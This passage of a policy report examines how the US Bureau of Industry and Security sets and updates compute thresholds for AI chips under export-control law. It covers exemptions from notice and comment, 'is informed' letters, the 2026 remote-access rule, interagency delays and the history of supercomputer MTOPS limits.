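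The determination changes little for export thresholds, since ECRA already lets BIS set them without notice and comment. The former official who spoke to Export Compliance Daily thought it could matter more for BIS's technology import rules under IEEPA, if the Commerce Department chose to rely on it. An agency that relied on the determination would avoid the delay of a comment period, but a court might later strike down the rule.

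No prominent ruling appears to have depended on the determination by late 2026. The dispute over H-1B visas, which allow employers to hire skilled foreign workers, gives some indication of how much weight it carries. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions, and the agencies carried out the order without taking comments. They later defended skipping comments partly by invoking the foreign affairs exemption. A federal district court in Massachusetts rejected that defense in June 2026 because the government had offered no evidence of undesirable international consequences. The court didn't mention the determination when it discussed the exemption, although the determination expressly covers the entry of people and had been published more than a year earlier.

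The case had other problems, including the court's finding that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorized, and another district court had upheld the policy in 2025. But the case shows that a failed attempt to skip notice and comment can delay a rule. After an appeals court order in July 2026, the government could not collect the payment. It then proposed a new fee of $103,265 through notice and comment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *US Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). The government was therefore starting the ordinary procedure about a year after trying to avoid it.

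### Routes for domestic rules

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over domestic industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Congress also exempted regulations under this act from the APA's rulemaking sections, but replaced them with a shorter procedure. The agency has to publish the regulation, allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in writing. In September 2024, BIS published a proposal to make AI developers report large training runs, rather than going straight to a final rule, because it was relying on this act and not ECRA.

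Under the act, an official can waive the comment period for a temporary regulation if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable. The agency must explain this finding and take comments for 30 days before making the regulation final. This is perhaps the closest domestic equivalent in existing law to a BIS interim final rule. The act's exemption does not cover the APA's sections on court review, so a company could challenge the claim of urgency in court. Congress also renews the act for limited periods, so a regulator could not rely on it permanently.

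Any agency, including a domestic AI safety regulator, can use the good-cause exception when notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it has to publish its finding and reasons with the rule. Courts usually accept the exception for emergencies and for minor corrections that nobody would contest. A regulator could make a good case for using it after discovering that models just below its threshold had a dangerous capability. A routine update would be harder to justify, because algorithmic progress is predictable and the regulator could have started earlier.

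A President can also set a threshold directly. In Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so the President does not have to take comments. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold of 10^26 operations this way. But the President still needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and Donohue notes that lower courts apply Franklin only where the President has final responsibility for the decisive step. If Congress gives the power to an agency head, the agency may still have to follow the APA when the President tells it to use that power. A threshold in an executive order is also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

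### A US company training in a US data center

Suppose the government wants every company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to test it for dangerous capabilities first. An American company buys its chips in the United States, trains the model in Texas and keeps the weights there. ECRA gives BIS power over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers some activities of US persons, such as work that supports chemical weapons or foreign military intelligence. Little of this applies to the company:

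| What the company does | Does export authority reach it? |
|---|---|
| Buys chips and installs them in Texas | No, because nothing leaves the country |
| Trains a model there | Not in itself |
| Shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee | Yes, because ECRA treats this as an export |
| Sends the weights to a data center abroad | Yes, though BIS needs a rule that controls those weights |
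| Rents computing power in Texas to a Chinese company | Not under the remote-access rule of November 2026 |

The last row may be surprising, since the remote-access rule exists to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. According to the National Law Review, the rule's text doesn't cover chips in a US data center because nobody has exported them. The regulations also define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change within a foreign country, so renting chips in Texas to a new tenant doesn't count. If the rule doesn't cover renting these chips to a Chinese company, it also doesn't cover an American company that uses its own.

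BIS could require a company to get a licence before sharing particular training methods with an engineer from a restricted country. But the licence would concern who may learn the methods, and the company could avoid needing one by keeping that engineer off the project. A licence requirement would be an odd way to require safety tests, and it would not restrict training at companies without such employees.

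Congress could solve the problem of reach by passing a law that requires the tests and puts BIS in charge, but that would not necessarily let BIS act quickly. ECRA's exemption from the APA covers functions exercised under its own subchapter, so a testing duty under a separate law would fall under the APA unless Congress added another exemption. The foreign-affairs clause would not help much, since testing a model in Texas does not clearly and directly involve relations with another government. Rubio's determination concerns movement across borders, so it would not cover the duty either.

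This follows the original design of the APA. Donohue quotes a 1946 House report explaining that "in no part of the bill is any agency exempted by name", because Congress chose to exempt functions instead. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both weapons programs and civilian licensing, treated its rules for licensing and distributing nuclear material as subject to the APA, but not its weapons research. For some rules on protecting secret nuclear data, it consulted selected experts instead of the public. An AI regulator with both domestic and export duties could end up with a similar division.

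Someone who wanted BIS to regulate domestic training could argue that this division matters less in practice, because most leading AI companies need BIS's permission for many things. They want to operate abroad, buy equipment through international supply chains and employ foreign researchers. BIS could make safety tests a condition of those permissions. The AI Diffusion Rule took a step in this direction by requiring American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States if they wanted its broadest authorization to build data centers overseas. A condition on an export licence can therefore affect what a company does at home, and BIS can change the condition without notice and comment.

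BIS can also interpret its powers broadly. The National Law Review reports that BIS now reads its October 2023 chip rule as having covered some remote access, although companies had understood that they could rent out computing power from data centers abroad. If BIS took an equally broad view of its power over domestic training, ECRA's bar on APA lawsuits would make it hard for a company to challenge it. A company could still sue on the grounds that BIS had acted wholly outside its statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

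This argument is strong for companies that need permission from BIS, but it does not establish BIS's authority over a company that trains and sells only in the United States. A company could also escape the conditions by giving up the permission they are attached to. The connection to exports must also be genuine. BIS could reasonably require a developer to secure its weights before sending them overseas, but a general duty to test every large model, whether or not anyone exports it, would be domestic safety regulation. BIS could impose that duty quickly under ECRA, but challengers could object that Congress never gave it the power to do so.

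## Making and changing a compute rule under export-control law

ECRA lets BIS skip the public stages that normally come before a rule takes effect, so most of the work on a chip threshold happens inside the government. After someone notices a problem, BIS drafts a rule, and other departments and the White House review it. Companies usually see the text only shortly before it takes effect. The law sets almost no minimum time for this work and no deadline. BIS has taken from about three months to about three years to respond to gaps in its chip rules.

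### From a problem to a binding rule

Chip rules often begin because someone has found a way around the last one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs no petition, public study or formal finding before it starts work, but it does have to learn of the problem, often from the industry it regulates. In the foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS explains that it was responding to public requests for further procedures. BIS also has technical advisory committees, which include industry experts and can meet in closed session, so it can get some technical advice without warning buyers in China that it is about to tighten a limit.

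Besides choosing a threshold, BIS has to define what counts towards it, which countries and companies the rule covers, and which sales are exempt. In the preamble to its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lists eleven sets of changes, including new wording in nine categories of controlled goods and five new "red flags", or warning signs that exporters must look out for. The remote-access rule of November 2026 runs to 132 pages, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS still has to do this technical work under ECRA, and any mistake in the text binds companies from the first day.

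ECRA then requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate, about the list of controlled items. It does not require their consent or set a time limit. In practice, a department can delay a rule by objecting to it, and Commerce can delay one by not moving the draft forward. The exemption from notice and comment may even slow this stage. When a regulator publishes a proposal, departments can keep arguing over the details while the public comments. An interim final rule binds at once, so departments have more reason to settle their disagreements before it is issued.

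OIRA's review comes next if the rule is significant, and it can take much less than the usual 90 days when the White House wants a rule published. The advance notice to Congress adds little time.

BIS then releases the text and can choose when it takes effect. In October 2022, some restrictions on chip-making equipment took effect on the day of release, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. One company told BIS that a later effective date would have prevented confusion, and another said that BIS staff had not seemed ready to explain the rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It nevertheless gave companies 30 days before most of the October 2023 changes took effect.

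BIS receives public comments after it issues a rule. It received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and answered them a year later in the preambles to its next two rules. It agreed with commenters that consulting industry beforehand reduces unintended consequences, but said that national security sometimes required it to act first. It had published the 2022 rule as an interim final rule partly because it expected some unintended effects and wanted to correct them afterwards.

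One commenter asked BIS to resume seeking industry's views before publishing rules. BIS answered that it had issued the vast majority of its older rules without proposing them first. The main exception was a reform in which the Commerce and State Departments moved goods from one control list to another. Those goods were already controlled, so proposing the changes first gave nobody a chance to buy them freely before the rules changed. The same reasoning would apply to a rule that raises a compute threshold or simplifies how to calculate it.

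### Letters that bind one company

BIS can impose a licence requirement faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter than by making a rule. Several parts of the export regulations allow BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for specified items because they might go to a forbidden use or user. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the notice. An official can give the notice orally, as long as BIS confirms it in writing within two working days. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or take comments on it.

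The first US limits on AI chips came in such letters. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS also used the letter to set a compute threshold, by extending the requirement to any future Nvidia chip that matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in data-center graphics chips, received a similar notice that affected its MI250.

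The public learned of this from Nvidia, which told investors at the end of August and warned that about $400 million of sales in that quarter might need licences. Within days, the government allowed Nvidia to continue some development work on the H100 in China. Six weeks after the letters, BIS put a similar two-part limit into the October 2022 rule.

Letters worked well here because only a few companies designed chips this powerful. Two letters covered most of the market, and BIS could write the general rule while the letters were in force. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a new supplier could have sold an equivalent chip without a licence. Competitors may also not know about the restriction. BIS would find it much harder to use letters against hundreds of data-center operators, some of which it may not know about.

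BIS can also use a letter to make a rule it has already released take effect sooner. The October 2023 rule gave industry 30 days and was due to take effect on 17 November. On 23 October, six days after the rule's release, the government told Nvidia, the largest seller of the affected chips, that the new requirement applied to its main data-center chips immediately.

The remote-access rule also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because specified items present an unacceptable risk of going to a restricted data center (National Law Review, 2026). This doesn't obviously let BIS lower the 12,000,000 threshold for a single company, because the threshold is part of the definition of the restricted use. But a licence requirement normally depends on what the exporter knows about the data center, and a letter from BIS removes any doubt about what the exporter knows.

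### Five changes to the chip rules

The table covers the five rules that set or tightened limits on chips and gives the time from each rule's release to the next.

| Rule | Released | Effective | Comments due | Threshold set or changed | Since previous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 (chip limits) | 31 January 2023, after an extension | 4,800 TPP combined with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second | First of its kind |
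| October 2023 update | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 4,800 TPP alone, or 1,600 TPP combined with a performance density of 5.92 | 12 months |
| Memory controls | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 14 March 2025, after an extension | Memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter | 13 months |
| Foundry due diligence | 15 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | 14 March 2025 | 30 billion transistors, as a test of whether a chip is presumed to need a licence | 6 weeks |
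| Remote access | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 19 January 2027 | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | 22 months |

BIS's announcement of the remote-access rule is dated 15 November, though most accounts give 16 November, when BIS filed the text for public inspection. The table leaves out a set of corrections from April 2024, the AI Diffusion Rule, and the January 2026 change in licensing policy.

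The 4,800 figure has not changed since 2022, although BIS did not yet call the measure TPP then. BIS has changed the conditions around it and added limits on other things. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), added a control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data. A Chinese company that designs its own processor still needs this memory, so BIS could slow such a company down without changing the limit on processors.

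Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and a dishonest customer can understate how powerful its chip will be. A foundry may not be able to work out the TPP itself, but it can estimate how many transistors it is printing. Under the foundry rule, BIS therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip exceeds the export limits unless a trusted designer vouches for it or a trusted packager confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion). For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS wrote later increases into the rule, to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, so it can loosen that limit without issuing another rule as ordinary chips gain transistors.

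The five rules mostly responded to workarounds, new technical bottlenecks or new kinds of transaction. None of them lowered an existing threshold on a schedule to keep up with better algorithms. BIS has used its speed to close gaps in what its thresholds cover, and there is little evidence that it has tried to keep them matched to a fixed level of AI capability.

### How redesigned chips led to the October 2023 update

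The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so slow connections can leave chips idle. By including the data-rate threshold, BIS could in theory restrict chips suited to large training runs while leaving others on sale.

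However, a chip escaped the rule if it failed either test, and lowering its connection speed was a smaller sacrifice than lowering its TPP. By early November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In March 2023 Nvidia followed with the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with slower connections. The H800 needed no licence, even though its TPP was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

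Slower connections were a modest handicap, because engineers can reorganize a training run so that the chips communicate less or keep calculating while they exchange data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Together those chips have about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit that BIS later set for remote access.

In October 2023 BIS removed the connection test. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data. That alone would have left another workaround, since a company could sell several smaller chips instead of one large one. BIS therefore added performance density:

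performance density = TPP / area of the chip's advanced circuits in square millimeters

The A100 measures about 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0 because its area would also halve. Each half would still need a licence, because the rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more. To get below that density, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive. BIS also created a lower tier, with limits of 2,400 and 1,600 TPP at lower densities, and allowed exporters to send some of those chips to China after notifying BIS.

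The new measure worked against the A800 and H800, though Nvidia soon designed another chip for China, the H20, that stayed below both tiers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the measure, it also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through a third country.

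BIS released the fix a little over eleven months after the A800 appeared. For nearly three of those months, until 31 January 2023, companies were still commenting on the October 2022 rule. BIS didn't have to wait for the comments, but they helped it simplify the rule, and it also worked with its advisory committees on the new limits. Much as in ordinary rulemaking, BIS published a text, took comments and issued a revised version a year later. But companies had to obey the first version throughout that year, while Nvidia was free to sell chips that got around it.

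### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The October 2023 rule made it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips, but it did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips in someone else's data center. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there served Chinese customers. Some chips were probably also smuggled into China, though companies that could rent computing power had less reason to smuggle hardware.

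BIS's solution was to regulate the data center's use, requiring a licence once restricted companies have access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP there. The rule counts only the computing power these customers can use, so a very large data center could serve a small Chinese customer without reaching the threshold. WilmerHale considers the threshold low because, under the AI Diffusion Rule, a small order could have included more than twice as much computing power without needing a licence.

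Several other provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

- The duty continues after the sale. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
- An exporter has to ask how the data center checks its customers. If the data center won't or can't give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use, as Holland & Knight point out.
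- A customer from an unrestricted country counts if it is training AI models for a Chinese company.
- Putting an American chip inside a foreign-made server doesn't take it outside the rule, even if the chip is only a small part of the server's value.

BIS made an exception for computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and the exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

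The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). This lets BIS respond more quickly if the data centers move.

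Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind. Comments close on 19 January, so companies have to prepare their licence applications before BIS has had time to answer their questions about what the rule means. Some chip designers had no 90-day period. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers in countries such as Israel, because the rule lets them qualify as "authorized" only if BIS has already approved them.

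### When the gap first became known

BIS knew about rented computing power by October 2023. In that month's chip rule, it said it was concerned that China could use cloud services to undermine the controls, and asked for comments on what to do about customers who rent computing power to develop powerful AI models. Counted from then, the delay lasted 37 months.

BIS responded during that time, but without a working licence requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the practice, but BIS never enforced it. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it warned in a policy statement, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, that supplying chips to data centers that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that did such training could also end up on the Entity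 List, BIS's list of companies that need special licences. Because the warning was about particular uses, a data center that trained ordinary commercial models for a Chinese company could still reasonably think it was acting lawfully.

The delay was 18 months, counting from the policy statement. Representative Michael Lawler had already introduced a bill in April 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Lawler told Congress the existing controls didn't cover such access. The House passed the bill. BIS supported it, so some of the delay may have come from waiting for Congress to settle whether BIS had the power it needed.

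Work on the final version seems to have been much quicker. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported by late August 2026 that a small group in the administration had been working on a rule in recent weeks. If serious drafting began then, it took roughly three months.

BIS gives a different account of the gap. It now maintains that the October 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company bought the chips or was going to use more than half of a data center's computing power remotely, and it has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, it could have stopped the largest arrangements years earlier by publishing its interpretation, without issuing a new rule. But its older guidance on cloud computing and its support for the bill both suggest that the rule did not require such a licence.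 October 2023 therefore seems a fair starting point for measuring the delay, whatever the rule meant.

### Disagreement between departments

BIS's announcement credited the remote-access rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency describing its own rule. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. However, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that Commerce was finalizing it, so BIS probably did some of the work.

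The departments were also arguing in public about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denied. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the lack of action. Two days later Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export-control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

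A committee of several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, so Commerce has no formal veto. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the changes. Bessent's complaint suggests that this gives Commerce considerable power to delay them, even when the other departments agree with each other.

On 16 November, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and, according to ABC News, suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China during a fragile trade truce. Commerce defended itself in a joint statement with the Justice Department, saying that it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and helped to inspect the company's sites the next month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce may have had good reasons not to list a company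 during an investigation, though the other departments evidently didn't find them sufficient.

This dispute was about restricting one company, so it doesn't prove that Commerce delayed the remote-access rule for the same reasons. Still, both decisions concerned Chinese companies' use of chips in Southeast Asia, involved the same officials and carried the same risk to relations with China. Disagreement probably explains part of the delay, but nobody has published enough about the internal discussions to say how much.

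A political scandal also seems to have affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS announced the rule three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have ended the argument over whether to release the rule, but it can't have been the rule's origin, since officials were working on it by August.

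### Time spent on procedure and time spent deciding

Three of the five rules have a reasonably clear starting point. The foundry rule's starting point is late October 2024, when reports appeared that analysts had found a processor made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI product from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. In November, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter restricting its sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and BIS released the rule in January.

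| Rule | Problem public by | Until release | From release to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 update | Early November 2022 | 11 months | 31 days |
| Foundry due diligence | Late October 2024 | Under 3 months | 1 day |
| Remote access | October 2023 | 37 months | 4 days |

The last column shows the formal waiting time after the government had settled on a text. BIS could have cut this wait to zero in each case. The wait was less than 0.5% of the total time for the remote-access rule, and about 8% even for the October 2023 update, where BIS chose to give companies a month.

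The months before release are harder to divide into stages because the government rarely says when one ended and another began. They include technical work, consultation with industry, clearance by other departments and any review by OIRA, as well as time when officials disagreed or gave the problem little attention. Some of this time would be necessary under any procedure. For example, someone had to invent performance density and check which chips it would cover.

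BIS used the same procedure for each rule, so the procedure can't explain such large differences in how long they took. The foundry rule was technically complicated, with presumptions, lists of approved companies and transistor counts, yet BIS finished it in under three months. It helped that companies had asked for clearer procedures, that a letter had already dealt with the most urgent case, and that the outgoing administration had to finish before 20 January. The remote-access rule had opponents inside the government, might have upset China and had no deadline. ECRA allowed BIS to issue it at any time during those 37 months, provided the administration could agree on its content.

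## How supercomputer export thresholds were updated from the 1990s on

BIS has limited exports of AI chips only since 2022, but the Commerce Department was already limiting exports of computers by their speed in 1992. It could change those limits without notice and comment, so their history is the longest record of an exempt agency keeping a compute threshold up to date. The government wanted the limits to slow other countries' work on weapons without costing American companies sales of ordinary computers.

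### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

Until 2006, the rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from the hardware's design rather than measured by timing the machine on real work. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), recounts that a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export limits. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not reflect how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors.

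Clusters were a bigger problem, because the limit applied to one machine and a buyer could link many smaller machines together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for China and Russia was 28,000. Clusters were an imperfect substitute because they were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs by hand.

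The replacement, adjusted peak performance, measures how fast a computer adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or longer, in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion such operations per second. The formula gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. This helped to separate special-order supercomputers from commercial machines, but it did not stop anyone from building a cluster. The measure also leaves out operations on shorter numbers, which make up much of the work AI chips do. The TPP measure that BIS now uses for chips includes these operations.

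The government took about ten years to replace MTOPS after the 1995 study. In 2002 the Commerce Department argued that it needed a new law to do so, because Congress had written MTOPS into a statute in 1997. An expert panel that Commerce convened in 2004 agreed on the new formula, and President George W. Bush adopted it in February 2006. He acted under the 1997 statute, which Congress had not amended to allow a new unit, so the legal obstacle seems to have been smaller than Commerce had thought.

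### The successive limits

In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had separate limits for civilian and military buyers until 2000. The table shows the civilian limit, above which an exporter needed a licence. The entries for 1992 and 1994 are general limits that predate the tiers.

| Announced | Limit | Rise |
|---|---|---|
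| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2-fold |
| February 2006 | 0.75 WT | New measure |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT (from 8.0) | 1.6-fold |

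The seven increases up to January 2002 raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. On average, they came about 16 months apart and multiplied the limit by 2.7 each time. But the government did not change the limit for 42 months after January 1996, and then announced five increases in 30 months.

From January 1996 to January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, or about 73% a year. A common rule of thumb at the time was that processor performance doubled every 18 months, which gives a 16-fold increase over the same six years. By that rule, the limit rose faster than processor performance over the whole period, but processors would have become about five times as fast during the 42 months when the limit did not change.

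Ordinary computers reached the lowest limits first. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a comparison from around 2001 that implies that mass-produced multiprocessor Pentium chips reached about 3,800 MTOPS. By the same rule of thumb, such chips would have passed 2,000 MTOPS, the limit for military buyers in Tier 3, towards the end of 1999. The government raised that limit to 6,500 only in early 2000. By 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 civilian limit would have covered many of them if left unchanged.

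The limit rose more slowly under the new measure, from 0.75 to 12.5 WT between February 2006 and September 2016, or about 30% a year.

### The report to Congress and the wait

In the 1990s Congress worried that American computers were reaching foreign weapons programs. A Chinese military research institute had reportedly obtained one from Sun Microsystems without a licence, and a Russian nuclear-weapons site had acquired 16 from IBM. Congress responded with a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The notes to *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduce the provision.

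An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice on within 24 hours, and several departments then had until the tenth day to object. If any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could change the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report on three things:

- how far other countries already sold computers between the old level and the new one
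- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The new level could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days. Congress shortened it to 60 days in October 2000, not counting days after either chamber had adjourned for the final time in a session. The wait for removing a country from the list is 120 days, which McLoughlin and Fergusson mistakenly give in one passage as the original period for a new level.

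The longer wait could leave a new level out of date before it took effect. Earlier notices included in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006* (2006) show an example. President Clinton reported to Congress on 30 August 2000 that he would raise the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS, and the new level took effect on 26 February 2001. He had already raised the licence limit to 85,000 MTOPS on 19 January. The notification level rose to match it on 20 March, after the shorter wait of 60 days.

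The wait applied directly only to the notification level, so the government could raise the licence limit sooner. For several months, an exporter could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China without a licence but still had to notify the government and wait to see whether it objected. If the right level was rising by 73% a year, a 180-day wait left the new notification level about 24% too low when it took effect, and a 60-day wait left it about 9% too low.

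### Agreement with other countries

The United States also coordinated its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. It had 33 members in 2002 and 41 by 2016. Members change the list by consensus, and each government then has to write the changes into its own rules. The arrangement is voluntary, so a member can act alone, as the United States did in January 2002 when it raised its licence limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000.

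State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make it harder to reach agreement on other goods. The other members did follow on this limit in December 2002. BIS then took another year to raise the figure in its general control list, although it had raised its licence limit for Tier 3 countries to that level in March 2002.

The change agreed in December 2015 shows which steps in the update took up the time. Its dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016).

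| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Wassenaar members agree to raise the limit from 8.0 to 12.5 WT | |
| 1 June 2016 | The President reports to Congress | Between 5 and 6 months |
| 31 July 2016 | The 60-day wait ends | 60 days |
| 20 September 2016 | BIS publishes a final rule, effective the same day | 51 days |

The process took more than nine months, and the congressional wait accounted for only two of them. BIS put the new limit into a rule that also revised 58 categories of goods, including machine tools, lasers and underwater cameras, and reorganized the controls on encryption. The rest of the package may have delayed the computer limit. Some related limits had fallen further behind. BIS raised the limit for one licence exception, covering computer software and technology, from 2.0 WT to 12.5 WT in one step.

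BIS also took 11 months to carry out a February 2002 Wassenaar change on microprocessors. So even without notice and comment, it took nine to twelve months to adopt changes the US government had already accepted.

### The evidence behind the numbers

GAO reviewed the President's reports and found the justifications inadequate for both increases in 2000 and for those in 2001, 2002 and 2006. The justifications for the 2000 increases did not mention that clusters already exceeded the new limits. In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO found that the President's report on the January 2001 increase recognized the growth of clusters but did not cover all the military uses or assess their effect on national security.

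The 2002 increase had the weakest factual basis. An industry coalition had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. The President's report predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (GAO, 2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002, and that some of the others had no plans to make one. Commerce could have formally studied what foreign companies sold, but officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

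There was also little sign that companies were losing much business because of the old limit. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but argued that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control anyway. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had been less sweeping, concluding that a cluster was not equivalent to a single high-performance machine.

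The change of measure in 2006 followed a two-year review, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) describes similar problems. The agencies had collected a lot of data on the world's computers but kept no record of why they chose 0.75 WT over the other limits they had considered. The President's report also did not mention that, of the 29 computers Commerce had approved for export under strict conditions since 2002, all but one would no longer need a licence.

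The Defense Department replied that analyzing every military use was impractical when computers changed so quickly, and that many exported machines would be obsolete within three to six years. This is a fair objection to the law's second requirement, which covers *all* significant uses. But GAO pointed out that the administration had not told Congress the task was impractical or asked it to change the law. GAO also doubted that a computer was harmless in other countries' hands just because the United States had moved on to faster ones.

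The reporting requirement therefore slowed the agency but did not get Congress the analysis it wanted. GAO could criticize a report, but the new limit still took effect.

### A limit that only went up

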